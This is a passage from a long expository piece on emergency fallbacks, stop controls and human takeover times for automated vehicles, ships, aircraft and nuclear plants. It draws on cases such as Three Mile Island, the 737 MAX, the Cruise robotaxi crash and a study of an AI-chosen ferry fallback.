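A spacecraft in safe mode switches off nonessential systems, keeps its solar panels pointed at the sun and waits for instructions. This preserves electrical power and gives people on the ground time to diagnose the fault. After its collision avoidance test, Jules Verne stayed in safe mode until controllers restarted its computers. Waiting works well in most of space because nothing is nearby and the craft can stay in orbit for a while without thrust.

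A drone uses energy to stay in the air, so its fallback must include a place to land. In a typical lost-link procedure, the drone waits briefly for the signal to return. If it doesn't, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to a chosen point and lands there. A large uncrewed aircraft may instead follow a preplanned route and switch its radar transponder to a code that alerts air traffic controllers to the lost link. The operator can't correct any of this after the link fails, so the preset height must clear every building on the way back. The landing point must also still be suitable when the drone returns, which it may not be if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved.

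For cars, the corresponding idea is the minimal risk condition. The UN's rules on automated lane keeping (Regulation No. 157) apply to cars with a driver who can take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until the driver takes over or the car stops. The UN's newer text covers automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver to take over, and treats the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

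An emergency manoeuvre is different from the condition it is meant to achieve, because a car can carry out the manoeuvre correctly and still end up in an unsafe place. It is easy to check that a car has stopped, but whether stopping there reduces the risk depends on the road, the traffic and the visibility.

A similar rule covers factory and farm machines that drive themselves. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. For machines under remote control, it requires an automatic stop if the driver loses control or no valid signal arrives within a set time.

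### Treating the symptom before finding the cause

Many emergency procedures are written instructions for people. They differ mainly in whether the reader has to know what is wrong before choosing which instructions to follow. Event-based procedures require the reader to identify the problem first. In a nuclear plant, for example, the crew identifies the accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and follows the instructions for it. A crew that misidentifies the accident, or faces two at once, may carry out every step correctly but be following the wrong instructions.

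The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed this weakness. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The gauge the operators relied on showed a high water level because it measured only one tank, while steam was displacing water elsewhere in the system. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and much of the core melted.

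American plants then adopted symptom-based procedures, which protect vital functions whatever caused the emergency. The crew checks whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water is cooling the core, whether heat can leave the plant, and whether the containment building is intact. If one of these functions is failing, the crew restores it before looking for the cause.

At Three Mile Island, the operators could have told from the temperature and pressure of the cooling water that it was boiling. A rule to keep the emergency pumps running whenever the water was near boiling would have protected the core, even if nobody had worked out that a valve was open.

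Diagnosis is still useful, because a crew that knows which pipe is leaking can isolate it and cool the plant down more efficiently. Many plants therefore kept their event-based procedures and have crews monitor the vital functions at the same time. If a function begins to fail, restoring it takes priority. NASA similarly gives priority to stabilising a spacecraft while others look for the fault.

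This approach depends on being able to list the vital functions and a safe action for each. For a reactor, the list is short. For a car in traffic, avoiding collisions is vital, but knowing that doesn't settle whether the car should brake or swerve.

### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

Critics object that an anomaly is by definition something designers did not plan for, so prepared procedures are least reliable in the situations where people most need them. A procedure also contains assumptions that its writers may not have noticed.

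In the Nogales crash, the pilot could not tell why the aircraft was descending after its engine lost power. According to the NTSB, he shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure. The aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact resumed. This was a sensible plan for a lost signal, but it required a working engine, and without one the aircraft continued to descend.

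Symptom-based procedures have a similar weakness, because the crew must be able to see the symptoms. A procedure that begins with checking the water level is of little use if the crew cannot read it. When the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, operators lost power to many of their instruments as well as their pumps, and they collected car batteries to power some of the gauges.

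Defenders reply that planners can often foresee an effect without foreseeing its cause. They don't have to imagine every reason an ATV might leave its corridor to know that it should move away from the station. Defenders can also point out that the alternative to a procedure is often a startled person with a few seconds to act, rather than the calm expert critics assume. Planners can also prepare equipment as well as instructions. After Fukushima, American nuclear plants acquired portable pumps and generators that crews can connect in several ways, whatever disabled the normal ones.

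The reply is convincing where one action is safe in nearly every case. An ATV could fly away from the station because it had empty space to fly into. The reply is weaker where the safe action depends on what is nearby, since moving away from one hazard can bring a vehicle closer to another. Procedures for such systems should state their assumptions, such as a working engine, and what to do if one is false. Training should include faults that the procedures do not cover, so people learn to notice when a procedure has stopped making sense.

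### Choosing from a prepared menu

Engineers in Norway have tried a compromise in which people prepare a set of safe manoeuvres and an AI model picks one in an emergency. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which they built for a small research ferry. The draft MASS Code called for a predefined fallback, and the engineers wanted one that could respond to the meaning of a scene. For instance, a blue and white flag on a buoy may mean that divers are below, but an ordinary collision-avoidance system measures the distance to the buoy and does not interpret the flag.

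After an alert, the system works as follows:

1. The software takes one picture from the forward camera and marks which parts of it are water.
2. It draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and keep a margin from everything else.
3. A vision-language model, which is an AI model that interprets images and text, receives the picture with the paths numbered. It picks one path, or 0 for staying in place, and describes the hazard and its choice in a few words.
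4. The ferry follows the path at 1 knot, about half a metre per second, until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

If the model times out or gives an unusable answer, or if no path is clear, the ferry stays in place. The model can't invent a manoeuvre, so at worst it can select an unsuitable path over open water. That can still be dangerous, because a diver or swimmer may be in what the software marks as water.

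The researchers tested a range of models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the scenes but took 59 seconds per answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The difference in scores was within the margin of error, and a one-minute delay could be dangerous for a boat near a fire.

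Another copy of GPT-5 gave these scores by comparing each answer with a description written by people. It was not told which company's model it was grading. OpenAI's models still scored highest, but a judge from the same family may score their phrasing higher. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones could well be faster or better.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked which paths in each picture they considered acceptable and which they considered best. The researchers ran each model three times per scene and took the majority choice. If there was a tie, the ferry stayed in place. They compared the models with fixed rules that used only geometry.

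| Method | Acceptable choice, of 40 scenes | Among the best choices, of 40 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 27 | 19 |
| Always stay in place | 18 | 15 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 | 5 |

GPT-5 took about 16 seconds and did better than both fixed rules in the table. It was clearly more likely than the always-starboard rule to pick one of the best options, but the margins of error overlap in the other comparisons because there were so few scenes. In 13 scenes, the raters as a group did not accept its choice. Staying in place, the simplest fallback, was among the best choices almost as often as the path GPT-5 picked.

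The benefit was clearer in the fire scenes. In simulations starting from the ten scenes, GPT-5's choices put the ferry an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while holding course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Results for GPT-5's choices ranged from 19.5 metres further away to almost 1 metre closer. After ten seconds, the ferry was on average slightly closer to the fire than when it started.

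Diver's flags and people in the water were much harder for the models to recognize because both were small in the picture. The models often mistook them for buoys or missed them. Sometimes a model that had missed the hazard still recommended slowing down and keeping clear. An operator reading that advice could easily assume the model had seen the hazard.

The researchers also ran the whole sequence on the water five times, using a diver's flag. In one run, the model identified the flag and chose a path up the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. The operator then took over from a control room and brought the ferry to the dock. But a person had triggered the alert, and the model, which the researchers had chosen because it did well on diver's flags, took about 30 seconds to respond, which is all the time the drifting ferry had in the earlier example. The runs show that the parts work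 together, but not that the system would detect a hazard and respond in time.

The way the operator takes over also deserves attention. The software combines the two sets of commands:

*force* = (1 − α) × *autonomy* + (0.5 + 0.5α) × *operator*

Here α rises from 0 to 1 as control passes to the operator. When α is 0, the automatic command has full weight and the operator's has half. If the automatic system is pushing the ferry forward and the operator pushes back equally hard, the ferry still pushes forward with half its original force. The two commands cancel out when α reaches one third, and the operator has full control only when it reaches 1. The gradual change makes the transfer smoother and lets the ferry return to automatic control if the signal drops partway. In an emergency, though, an operator who pulls back on the joystick probably expects the command to take full effect.

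Christensen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. It used a single camera in one harbour, and they did not test it at night or in rain or spray. It chose a path once per alert and did not revise that choice if the scene changed. They recommend a model that answers in under 10 seconds and repeatedly rechecks its choice, and a slower model for when there is time. A simpler improvement would be to slow or hold the ferry as soon as the alert sounds, where that is safe, and let the model choose a path afterwards.

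### Designing the emergency controls

The ATV panel offered four ways to interrupt an approach, and a supervisor under pressure probably can't choose well among many more. The options should differ in their effects, and their names should describe what the vehicle will do. ESCAPE and ABORT don't meet these criteria, since both sent the vehicle away. A single button could have tried the main system first and switched to the backup if the vehicle did not respond. The crew would not have had to choose between ESCAPE and ABORT, but the button would have needed a reliable way to detect the failure.

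People disagree about how well to guard emergency buttons. The covers on the ATV's emergency buttons had to be unscrewed, and Gerst called them a psychological barrier that made him ask whether he really wanted to do this. Under ISO's standard, by contrast, designers should prevent accidental presses mainly by placing the button sensibly, and should add a protective surround only if nothing else is practicable, as IDEC's *ISO13850* explains. The button should be red, on a yellow background where there is one, with no text.

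A guarded ABORT button and an unguarded factory stop button both suit their purpose. ESA could have lost a spacecraft to an accidental ABORT, and the crew had time to remove the covers before the ship came close. A needless stop in a factory usually loses some production, but a worker can lose a hand if the stop is delayed by two seconds. The guard should therefore depend on how much harm a false press would do and how much time is available, and a supervisor should be able to remove it before a risky phase.

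More people should be able to stop a system than to steer it. NASA's Astrobee, a small robot that flies inside the space station, accepts most commands only from the control station in charge of it. But any control station can tell it to stop moving or to idle its propulsion, according to NASA's *Command Dictionary*. This means that someone who notices a danger can stop the robot even if their station isn't in charge of it.

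The stop command also needs its own path to the machine, including at the supervisor's end. ATV commands travelled over three channels and could still get through if two failed. With portable control panels, someone may grab one that is no longer connected. ISO requires at least one permanently available stop device on the machine itself and a way to tell active devices from inactive ones, for example by lighting up the active ones.

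The EU's rule for remote supervisors permits their commands only while they can see the machine's movements and surroundings, directly or on a screen. This is sensible for starting or moving a machine, but applied literally, the rule would also block stop commands when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor may most want to use them.

Supervisors then need to know whether the command worked. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the system signalled the relief valve to close, and the operators mistakenly took this to mean that the valve had closed. In a less dangerous case in 2012, a cosmonaut sent the third ATV the command to begin undocking, but it apparently never reached the docking mechanism, according to CBS News' *European cargo ship undocking aborted*, and the ship stayed attached. If an ABORT command had been lost in the same way, the crew's sheet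 suggested only pressing the button again.

The display should therefore show separately whether the supervisor has pressed the button, whether the system has received the command, and whether the vehicle has done what it should. The last must be based on a measurement of the effect, such as the growing distance between the ship and the station. The ATV crew could check this themselves by holding a plastic ruler against the video screen. In the Norwegian trials, operators also wanted the screen to always show who was in control, and to mark the hazard and the planned path on the camera picture, with only a few words of text.

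Finally, the procedure should list what to check before deciding that the emergency is over, and who may give permission to continue. A vehicle that has fled or stopped may be in a different place, with less fuel and some equipment switched off. ISO requires a machine's instructions to include finding out why someone pressed the emergency stop button before resetting it, and restarting the machine is a separate action. The ATV's Resume command was suitable after a brief hold, but after survival mode, controllers had to restore the ship's systems in stages.

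## Whether a person can take over in time

Advocates of direct control and advocates of prepared procedures agree that a takeover takes some of the available time, but they disagree about whether enough remains for the person to prevent harm. Experiments should be able to settle this, but researchers stop timing at different points, so a reassuring result may cover only the beginning of a takeover.

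A supervisor who takes over first reacts, for example by looking up at the road, and a little later has hands on the controls and can use them. Control is effective only once the supervisor also understands the situation and can act without making it worse. A driver who quickly grabs the wheel but swerves into an occupied lane has not taken effective control.

UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* describes an experiment that shows how far apart these points are. UDV, which researches accidents for German insurers, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. The car drove itself until it asked them to take over. After a heavily distracting task, 90% of drivers had reached each stage within these times:

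| Stage | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at the mirrors and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

A driver who hasn't looked in a mirror can't know whether the next lane is free, although looking doesn't prove that the driver understands the traffic. At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 metres in 7 seconds and 470 metres in 15. An engineer who treats a driver's hands on the wheel as a completed takeover will therefore allow less than half the distance that some drivers need.

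### How quickly drivers respond

Most experiments measure how long it takes the driver to first use the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Earlier reviews had covered 25 experiments at most. In every experiment, drivers had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals until a request or a hazard prompted them to take over. Researchers measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Many of the researchers counted a steering movement of 2 degrees, or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, as a response.

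The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why they varied, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which keeps most other things equal.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
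| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A request to take over, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or vibration, instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

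The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from at most five experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even when researchers compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. The slowest average in the collection, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found the same pattern with shorter time limits. Drivers given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds.

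A shorter takeover time is therefore not always better. Several experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time. They recommend giving drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles. They also recommend training drivers to take over and banning handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent.

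All these drivers sat in a car or a car simulator, and only five of the experiments used a real car. A remote driver can't feel the car moving, sees the road after a slight delay and may know nothing about the trip so far, so the figures are probably too optimistic for remote driving.

### Why averages mislead

A takeover fails when one person is too slow, however fast people are on average. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that drivers take an average of 3 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The proportion who need more than *b* seconds is then

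*P*(*T* > *b*) = 1 − Φ((ln *b* − 0.987) / 0.472),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Time budget | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% |
| 5 seconds | 9% |
| 7 seconds | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

A budget of 7 seconds is more than twice the average response time, but one driver in 50 would still miss it. If a fleet of cars made 10,000 such requests a day, about 200 would fail. These times also cover only the driver's first response, not the return to good control.

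Average response times from real experiments are harder to interpret. Researchers usually leave out people who never respond, because they have no response time to record, and this lowers the average most in the experiments where the most people failed to respond. Most of the experiments also tested each person several times, and people respond about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. A driver on the road may go months without a takeover request, and may have to respond in time to the first one to avoid a crash.

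People in an experiment are also awake and expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues point out that real accidents may come from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average is some indication of slow responses. But they say their results can't predict crashes or show what time budget is safe.

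### Taking over a ship

Experiments with remote ship operators more closely resemble the situation of most supervisors in industry. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised simulated ships, and each dealt with two critical events. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, while in the other, the person had to notice the problem and take control without being asked.

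The researchers compared gamers with trained navigators. Participants watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one ship or three, and had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without a decision support system. They performed worse with three ships, with only 20 seconds and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

Participants' boredom depended on how long they had been watching, but this had only minor effects on their performance. That result is more encouraging than Bainbridge's account of monitoring, although half an hour is about the limit she gave for effective visual attention. A supervisor on an eight-hour shift might do much worse. The experiment had 32 participants, and its five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, so it is better evidence about each factor separately than about how they combine.

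Twenty seconds may be too short for most people to take over, even in good conditions. Christensen and colleagues cite the first experimental results on highly automated inland vessels, by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In the earlier example, the ferry's supervisor had 28 seconds after the fault was detected, and could succeed only by taking over almost as fast as these results suggest is realistic.

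A merchant ship's captain is not always on the bridge and may be asleep in a cabin when the officer on watch calls about a problem. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, treated this as a model for future ships that sail themselves with a small crew on board. From the captain's point of view, a ship under another officer already runs unsupervised until someone asks for help.

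In a 2025 survey, 47 qualified captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. More experienced captains did not report being faster.

The researchers also asked captains about two incidents. In the most stressful one they could remember, captains took an average of 3.1 minutes to take over and had 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late. In the most recent one, they took 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 minutes. The response times were nearly the same, and Wróbel and colleagues suggest this is because captains can't judge how urgent a call is until they reach the bridge.

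On average, this leaves about 5 minutes to act, even in the stressful cases. But the slowest captains said they needed 10 minutes in an emergency, longer than the average time available. Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes, during which a container ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

These figures are recollections, and people remember durations badly. The sample is small, and the captains' times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator in a control room does not have to make. But a captain arriving on the bridge finds an officer who can explain the problem. Of the 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as fully effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms that highly. Eleven said the alarms had not helped at all. An operator taking over from software alone might save the time of the walk but lose some of it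 working out what the alarms mean.

### Pilots and unexpected faults

Pilots may take over more reliably than drivers because they train far more for emergencies. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) examines when an autopilot that can no longer control the aircraft adequately should request help. Autopilots commonly disengage when they become ineffective, which can return control to the pilot at the worst moment.

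The researchers proposed basing the alert on the aircraft's remaining capacity to manoeuvre. A control surface can move only so far, and the closer the autopilot gets to that limit, the less it can correct anything else. In a desktop simulation, 15 people, including one airline pilot, watched an autopilot follow a moving target. After 50 seconds, a fault suddenly changed how the aircraft responded. Participants were to take over with a joystick when they heard an alert, which sounded immediately, after 1.1 seconds (when the measure of remaining capacity triggered it), or after 5.5 seconds.

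| Alert | Delay after the fault | Reaction after the alert | Tracking error over the flight | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 0.98 s | 354 | 82 |
| Based on remaining capacity | 1.1 s | 0.99 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 1.07 s | 383 | 216 |

The timing of the alert affected how well participants controlled the aircraft, although they reacted about a second after the alert in every case. The late alert led to the largest error, though still less than the 478 that the autopilot produced when it kept control throughout. The immediate and capacity-based alerts led to nearly the same error over the whole flight.

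The researchers also found that the capacity-based alert gave the smoothest transfer, which they measured as the rise in error from the 10 seconds before the fault to the 10 seconds after it. But the second period starts at the fault, not at the takeover, and with the late alert the failing autopilot was in control for almost two thirds of it. The figure of 216 therefore shows the effect of waiting and doesn't necessarily mean that people handled the transfer badly. A test of a milder fault, with only three people, showed no clear difference in smoothness between the alerts.

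One second is about the fastest reaction to expect in a takeover, since participants had practised, were waiting for a sound, and had only one task when they heard it. They didn't have to decide whether to take over or which control to use.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how pilots respond when they have to recognise a problem themselves. They presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that pilots practise regularly, including an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift). The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when an emergency arose as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots when the same emergency arose unexpectedly.

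These pilots knew the procedures, but they had practised carrying them out much more than recognising when to use them, because pilots usually know which emergency is coming in a training session. This is a problem for advocates of both prepared procedures and direct control, since both approaches rely on the supervisor to recognise the situation. The European ground teams practised recognition, the skill that Casner and colleagues found lacking, when they rehearsed the cargo ship's escape without knowing which fault to expect.

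### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show the danger of assuming that pilots will recognise a fault immediately. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what the pilots did with what Boeing had expected them to do.

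The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle sensors could activate it. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop MCAS from doing this again, they had to turn off the tail's electric motor with another pair of switches and adjust the tail by hand.

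When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, and immediately readjust the tail stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing assumed they would carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off its motor. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

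Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have done. Pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause MCAS to do this, so the pilots did not experience the fault's other effects.

On both accident flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. This also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. Each disagreement triggered its own alert. With all these warnings active, the pilots had to work out which procedure to follow first. Boeing had tested whether pilots could respond to a runaway stabiliser, but not whether they could recognise one while dealing with the other warnings.

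The Lion Air pilots were already flying by hand, so they did not need time to reach the controls. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered each movement, though not fully for the last few. By the measure that most driving experiments use, these responses were successful takeovers, but the pilots had not found the cause and never turned off the trim motor.

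A different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the tail was moving by itself, and the captain turned off the motor that moved it. He turned it back on, the problem returned, and he turned it off again. They adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian pilots also discussed the switches and, judging by the flight data, turned off the motor. But the correct diagnosis was not enough, because the earlier movements had left the aircraft badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

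According to the NTSB, the three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The agency based its recommendations on preliminary findings while other countries were still investigating the two crashes, and it was not trying to judge the pilots. It compared their situation to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked speed sensors.

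In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB said that manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a fault should consider every alert the fault could produce, and should change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It also said the FAA should develop better ways to test such assumptions and require tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts arrive together.

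Advocates of direct control can point out that MCAS was itself an automatic response and that only people could stop it, as the crew of the earlier flight did. But Boeing had relied on pilots to make up for software that could act repeatedly on one faulty sensor. A safer design limits what the software can do before anyone has to diagnose a fault. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each event.

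### Time budgets in different industries

Whether a person can take over in time depends as much on the industry as on the person. Someone taking over a car in traffic has very little time. Someone taking over a ship in a harbour has more, but also needs longer to understand what is happening. Nuclear engineers have dealt with the problem by designing plants so that operators don't have to act quickly.

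| Situation | Time available | Time people need |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a hazard | Often 3–7 seconds in experiments | 2.7 seconds on average for a first response, 12–15 seconds for most distracted drivers to check mirrors and speed |
| Automated vessel in confined waters | 20 or 60 seconds in the remote-operator experiment | More than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios |
| Merchant ship with the captain off the bridge | 8–10 minutes on average, by captains' estimates | About 3 minutes on average, up to 10 |
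| Nuclear plant | 30 minutes or more, by design | Many minutes, if the cause is unclear |

German nuclear rules require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without help from the operators. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours without operator action. Operators can still act sooner, but because the plant does not depend on it, they have time to compare instruments and notice a mistake before acting on it. At Three Mile Island, the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency pumps less than five minutes after the accident started.

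A car can't keep itself safe for 30 minutes while it waits for a person to act, but its designers can sometimes give the driver more time. For example, a car that can drive itself only on motorways can locate the end of the motorway kilometres in advance. It can prompt the driver to take over a minute before the exit and slow down if nobody responds. It can't give that much warning of an unexpected obstacle, such as a tyre on the road.

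### Who should respond first

Direct control is a credible first response when even a slow supervisor can regain good control and still have time for the action to work. The average captain on the open sea meets this condition, though the slowest ones in the survey might not. An operator also meets it when the machine is standing still in a safe place, as the bolting robot was. A driver who gets a minute's notice of a motorway exit meets it too, provided the car can cope if the driver doesn't respond.

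An operator who gets no warning cannot be relied on to take over within 20 seconds, especially when supervising three ships. In a harbour, the evidence therefore favours a vessel that first slows down, holds its position or otherwise gains time by itself, where that is safe. Advocates of direct control have little reason to object, because the operator can still take over a few seconds later and is more likely to succeed.

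A car has to be able to respond safely to a sudden hazard without a driver's help. Some drivers will brake in time, and the car should let them, but its safety can't depend on their doing so. Relying on a remote driver is even riskier, because latency delays their response.

The 737 MAX complicates this division, because the automatic response was itself the danger. A system that acts before a person does needs evidence from more than one sensor and a limit on how much it can do without a person's agreement. It also needs an off switch that a supervisor can find and use without first diagnosing the fault. Manufacturers should test that switch with people who don't know which fault is coming and who have to deal with every alarm it would set off.

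## When stopping adds to the danger

A supervisor who slows a ferry or cuts the power to a motor gains time only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. Many emergency controls rest on this assumption, which holds under three conditions:

- The machine can stay as it is without power, control or attention.
- It has stopped somewhere harmless.
- Nobody depends on it to keep working.

A lathe in a workshop normally meets all three conditions. A hospital ventilator meets the first two, but the patient needs it to breathe. A burning train can stand still indefinitely, but in a tunnel it should usually keep going to the next station or the exit, where passengers can get out more easily. Even a software agent can leave work half-finished when it stops.

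### Machines with no safe resting state

A fixed-wing aircraft needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts. If it has six minutes of charge left and needs four to fly home, a supervisor who tells it to wait has two minutes to decide what to do next.

A nuclear reactor stays hot after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission go on releasing heat. A common approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives this heat as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power:

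*P* / *P*₀ = 0.0622 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

Here *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. A reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still produces about 180 megawatts one second after shutdown, 30 after an hour and 13 after a day. At Fukushima Daiichi, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, almost an hour before the tsunami disabled most of their cooling. The heat they still produced was enough to melt all three cores.

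A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. If a stop button cuts its power, it may fall on the person the button was meant to protect. The robot could instead crouch or sit down before switching off, but this takes time and relies on motors and software that may be faulty. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. Until designers can guarantee a safe descent, people need to stay out of reach of a falling robot.

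A stopped car is stable, but it may be in the way. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025 and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Companies therefore have good reason to make their cars pull over instead of stopping where they are, although pulling over can be much worse.

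### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian, the company commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with a California regulator, with parts of the technical analysis blacked out. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

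At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled.

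| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | Its traction control reacts as her body resists the movement |
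| 5.8 s | It detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car first stopped for a twentieth of a second. It then moved again, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped a second time because its wheels were turning at different rates. It had not recognised that someone was underneath. If the wheel speeds had not differed, it might have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet.

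Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might still have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman puts more weight on Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as she landed in its lane. They agree about what happened next. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

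### What the car had misjudged

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions and stay still after others. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

The software inferred where the impact had occurred from the object's last tracked position. But the woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the dragging.

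A mistake in the car's map contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software classified the car as not yet in an acceptable place to stop.

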